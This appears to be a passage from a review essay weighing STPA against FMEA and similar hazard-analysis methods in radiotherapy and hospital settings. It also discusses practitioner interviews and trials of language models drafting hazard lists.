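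Another clinic, using FMEA, came closer to a fair test. According to Foote and colleagues, Wegener and colleagues analysed Ethos in advance, then compared their analysis with all the safety events that staff reported in the first year. Some of the original concerns did not apply, and the analysis had missed several failures. These misses do not show that STPA would have done better, because a team that compares an old list with incident reports is more likely to notice gaps than a team that updates its list as it goes.

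Hindmarsh and colleagues report no comparison with later incidents, but their concern about tracking settings matches a remaining risk that Accuray lists in the machine's manual. This match supports the finding, although the hospital could also have learned of the risk by reading the manual.

### STPA compared with FMEA

Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, applied STPA to a tomotherapy system and compared the results with an FMEA that Broggi and colleagues had published in 2013 and 2015. They found 99 unsafe control actions and report that the FMEA found 74 failure modes. But elsewhere in the article they count 104 failure modes, made up of 38 in imaging and defining the target, 36 in planning and 30 in delivery. The figure of 74 matches the total without the delivery stage. If 104 is right, the FMEA list was longer than the STPA list. They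 do not count how many hazards appear on both lists.

The two analyses' treatment of one mistake, irradiating the wrong patient, is more informative than their totals. The FMEA gives the cause as "lack of attention". The STPA gives five scenarios, including one in which a patient with a similar name answers "yes" over the intercom and one in which the operator assumes that the reception desk has already checked the patient's identity. These scenarios suggest specific remedies, such as keeping the machine locked until the patient's wristband matches the treatment file, whereas a remedy for inattention is much harder to design.

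A good FMEA team could also have asked why the operator's attention lapsed. Broggi and colleagues had a different scope and had already published their work when Yamaguchi and Thomas did theirs. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Other comparisons have similar weaknesses. *Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze safety in radiation therapy* (Silvis-Cividjian, Verbakel and Admiraal, 2020) identified 142 potentially unsafe control actions in an established treatment process and compared them with the results of an earlier health-care FMEA. An MIT thesis, *A systems theoretic application to design for the safety of medical diagnostic devices*, judged a method based on Leveson's accident model more effective than the manufacturer's original analysis of a diagnostic machine. But the newer analysis was done after an accident, which is much easier to explain in hindsight than to foresee.

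In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) conclude that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. This conclusion is more modest than the STPA handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. Yamaguchi and Thomas's figures cannot show which view is right without a count of the findings the methods share.

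### When two methods share less than half their hazards

Potts and colleagues measured the overlap between two other methods, a version of FMEA adapted for health care (HFMEA) and the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. They studied a London service in which pharmacists use decision-support software to manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, with the same mix of jobs, each used one of the methods. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service.

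| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The matches differ slightly between columns because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as a single item. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating, and none had a full match on the SWIFT list. One of the 12 was that staff might not understand the limits of the decision-support algorithm.

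The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. If partial matches count as half, HFMEA found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If it also found about 37% of all the risks in the service, its 72 risks imply a total of nearly 200. Potts and colleagues used a more exact version of this calculation and estimated 190. The two groups together found about 110, which would leave about 80 undiscovered. The calculation assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than others, the true total is probably higher.

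Some of the missing risks were serious. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists because the diagram covered only what the service controlled directly. The HFMEA group raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure, and never returned to it.

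The results may differ because of the people rather than the methods. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two teams applied FMEA to the same process. Their maps of the process were similar, but they identified few of the same risks and disagreed about how severe those were. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' analyses of antibiotic use with the hospital's incident reports, among other things. Potts and colleagues cite it as another case in which a hazard analysis agreed poorly with other evidence.

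### Why a longer list is not proof of a better analysis

In three of the radiotherapy STPAs, the number of unsafe control actions depends mostly on how many control actions the team drew.

| Study | Control actions | Unsafe control actions | Unsafe actions per control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | 119 | 496 | 4.2 |
| Hindmarsh and colleagues | 21 | 108 | 5.1 |
| Yamaguchi and Thomas | 26 | 99 | 3.8 |

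Analysts ask about four types of unsafe action for each control action, so each control action tends to produce about four entries. A team that splits "approve the plan" into "approve the outlines" and "approve the dose" will probably add about four entries without discovering anything new, and splitting every control action in two will roughly double the total. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of other STPAs because each team makes its own choices about the diagram.

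A fairer comparison would use incidents that the analysts had not seen. Suppose a hospital has reports of ten such incidents. One team's list has 500 entries and covers nine of them, and another's has 100 entries and covers eight. A hospital with time to deal with only 60 entries might reasonably prefer the shorter list, particularly if the extra incident that the longer list covers was minor.

### Objections to STPA, and replies

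The results may depend on who does the analysis. At Massachusetts General, physicists led it, and one of the two safeguards they proposed most often was oversight by physicists or other colleagues. They may well be right, but a team of therapists might have proposed something else. Foote and colleagues summarise another STPA of Ethos, in which Wong and colleagues recommended reducing the number of staff needed for a treatment. Both teams recommended better training.

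Defenders of STPA can reply that the older methods have the same problem, as the FMEA studies show, and that an STPA diagram at least lets an outsider see who is missing from it. Foote and colleagues had a second physicist and the resident review each step and asked the dosimetrists to review the whole analysis, but they acknowledge that another team might still get different results.

STPA also does not rank hazards by probability, so a team has to find another way to decide what to address first. Hindmarsh and colleagues asked the hospital's staff to rate how interesting each scenario was from 1 to 10, and they admit that the answers reflect recent experience in one department. FMEA ranks failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for how often the failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. But these scores are usually judgments too, and the product can mislead.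 In the tomotherapy FMEA, misidentifying the patient scored 84, and the team considered any product below 125 acceptable. A hospital can do better by using STPA to decide which errors to look for and then measuring how often its own software and staff make them.

The tables' size is a practical problem. Hospital staff in the Synchrony study had to rate 595 scenarios, and 440 of them ended up in the "uninteresting" category. Hindmarsh and colleagues reply that many of these were uninteresting because existing checks already covered them, and that reviewing them can reveal redundant checks. They also recommend limiting the losses considered to truly unacceptable outcomes. Their own analysis counted mental distress as a hazard, which brought in many minor scenarios. When the system changes, a team needs to revise only the affected parts of the analysis.

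No test can prove that an STPA is complete, because the team may have overlooked a controller or a context. The same is true of any method that relies on imagination. The warfarin study offers a partial remedy, since two teams could analyse the same ward separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how much they both missed. That would roughly double the cost, so a hospital might do it only for the part of the system its staff worry about most.

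Analysts find a feedback loop only if someone draws it, and the opioid team analysed just two of the seven loops it identified. The Massachusetts results suggest another possible loop. Foote and colleagues count rushing among the causes of unsafe actions, and delay and repeated work among the consequences, but they tally causes and consequences separately. Together, these could form a reinforcing loop in which a rushed therapist makes a mistake, the team has to repeat the step, the session runs late and everyone rushes more. STPA's diagram and tables can help a team find such a loop by tracing where each consequence leads, and they help more than a list of separate failures would. However, the analysts must draw the system boundary widely enough. Hindmarsh and colleagues left out the wider hospital, the vendor and the regulators, so their diagram could not include a loop that passes through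 a software update.

### Interviews with 30 practitioners

A method also has to be one that people will use. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Shalaleh Rismani, who later helped develop PHASE, and the other researchers introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion.

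Participants thought both STPA and FMEA would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA starts with the people who could lose something and places the model among other systems. Several doubted that control loops could describe social relationships accurately, and others asked how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Some already worked in ways that resembled FMEA but found parts of STPA unfamiliar.

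Most of the obstacles participants described were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a hazard analysis can delay a launch. The people with the right knowledge are often outside the team, and finding them and explaining the project takes time. One product manager said that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before adopting it, and there is still little such evidence.

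These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and there was not enough time to discuss loss scenarios properly. Most of the companies were large technology firms, so the interviews are more relevant to vendors and cannot show how a hospital would respond.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

If time and expertise are the main obstacles, a language model could write the first draft of the analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried this with GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. They list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50. It also generated 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard, and the researchers chose and combined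 a few of them.

Some of the results were useful. The researchers write that they would not have anticipated the app sending people to ecologically sensitive areas. When they examined their new safeguards, they found they had designed a monitoring dashboard without ensuring that anyone would check it. The VA's override data went unread because of the same gap.

Other entries are hazards only in a loose sense. One is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. A team that accepted this entry would be choosing a remedy before identifying the problem.

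Hong and colleagues argue for an approach and illustrate it with one app, so their counts don't measure accuracy. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may do better. To measure accuracy, researchers could have a model and an expert team analyse the same ward separately, then report what share of the unsafe actions the experts identified were also found by the model, and what share of the model's additional entries the experts accepted. Any STPA of that ward would have to be unpublished, because the model might otherwise repeat it from its training data.

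A model also has no information about a particular ward beyond what someone supplies. It could suggest that an alarm might not reach the nurse, but not that the phone spends most of the shift charging at the desk. Tools of this kind need the logging and version checks that *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls for.

Staff who review a model's draft list of hazards are themselves using decision support, and they may accept a fluent draft too readily. A hospital could ask them to list hazards themselves before they see the draft. It could also remove a few known hazards from the draft and count how many the reviewers add back.
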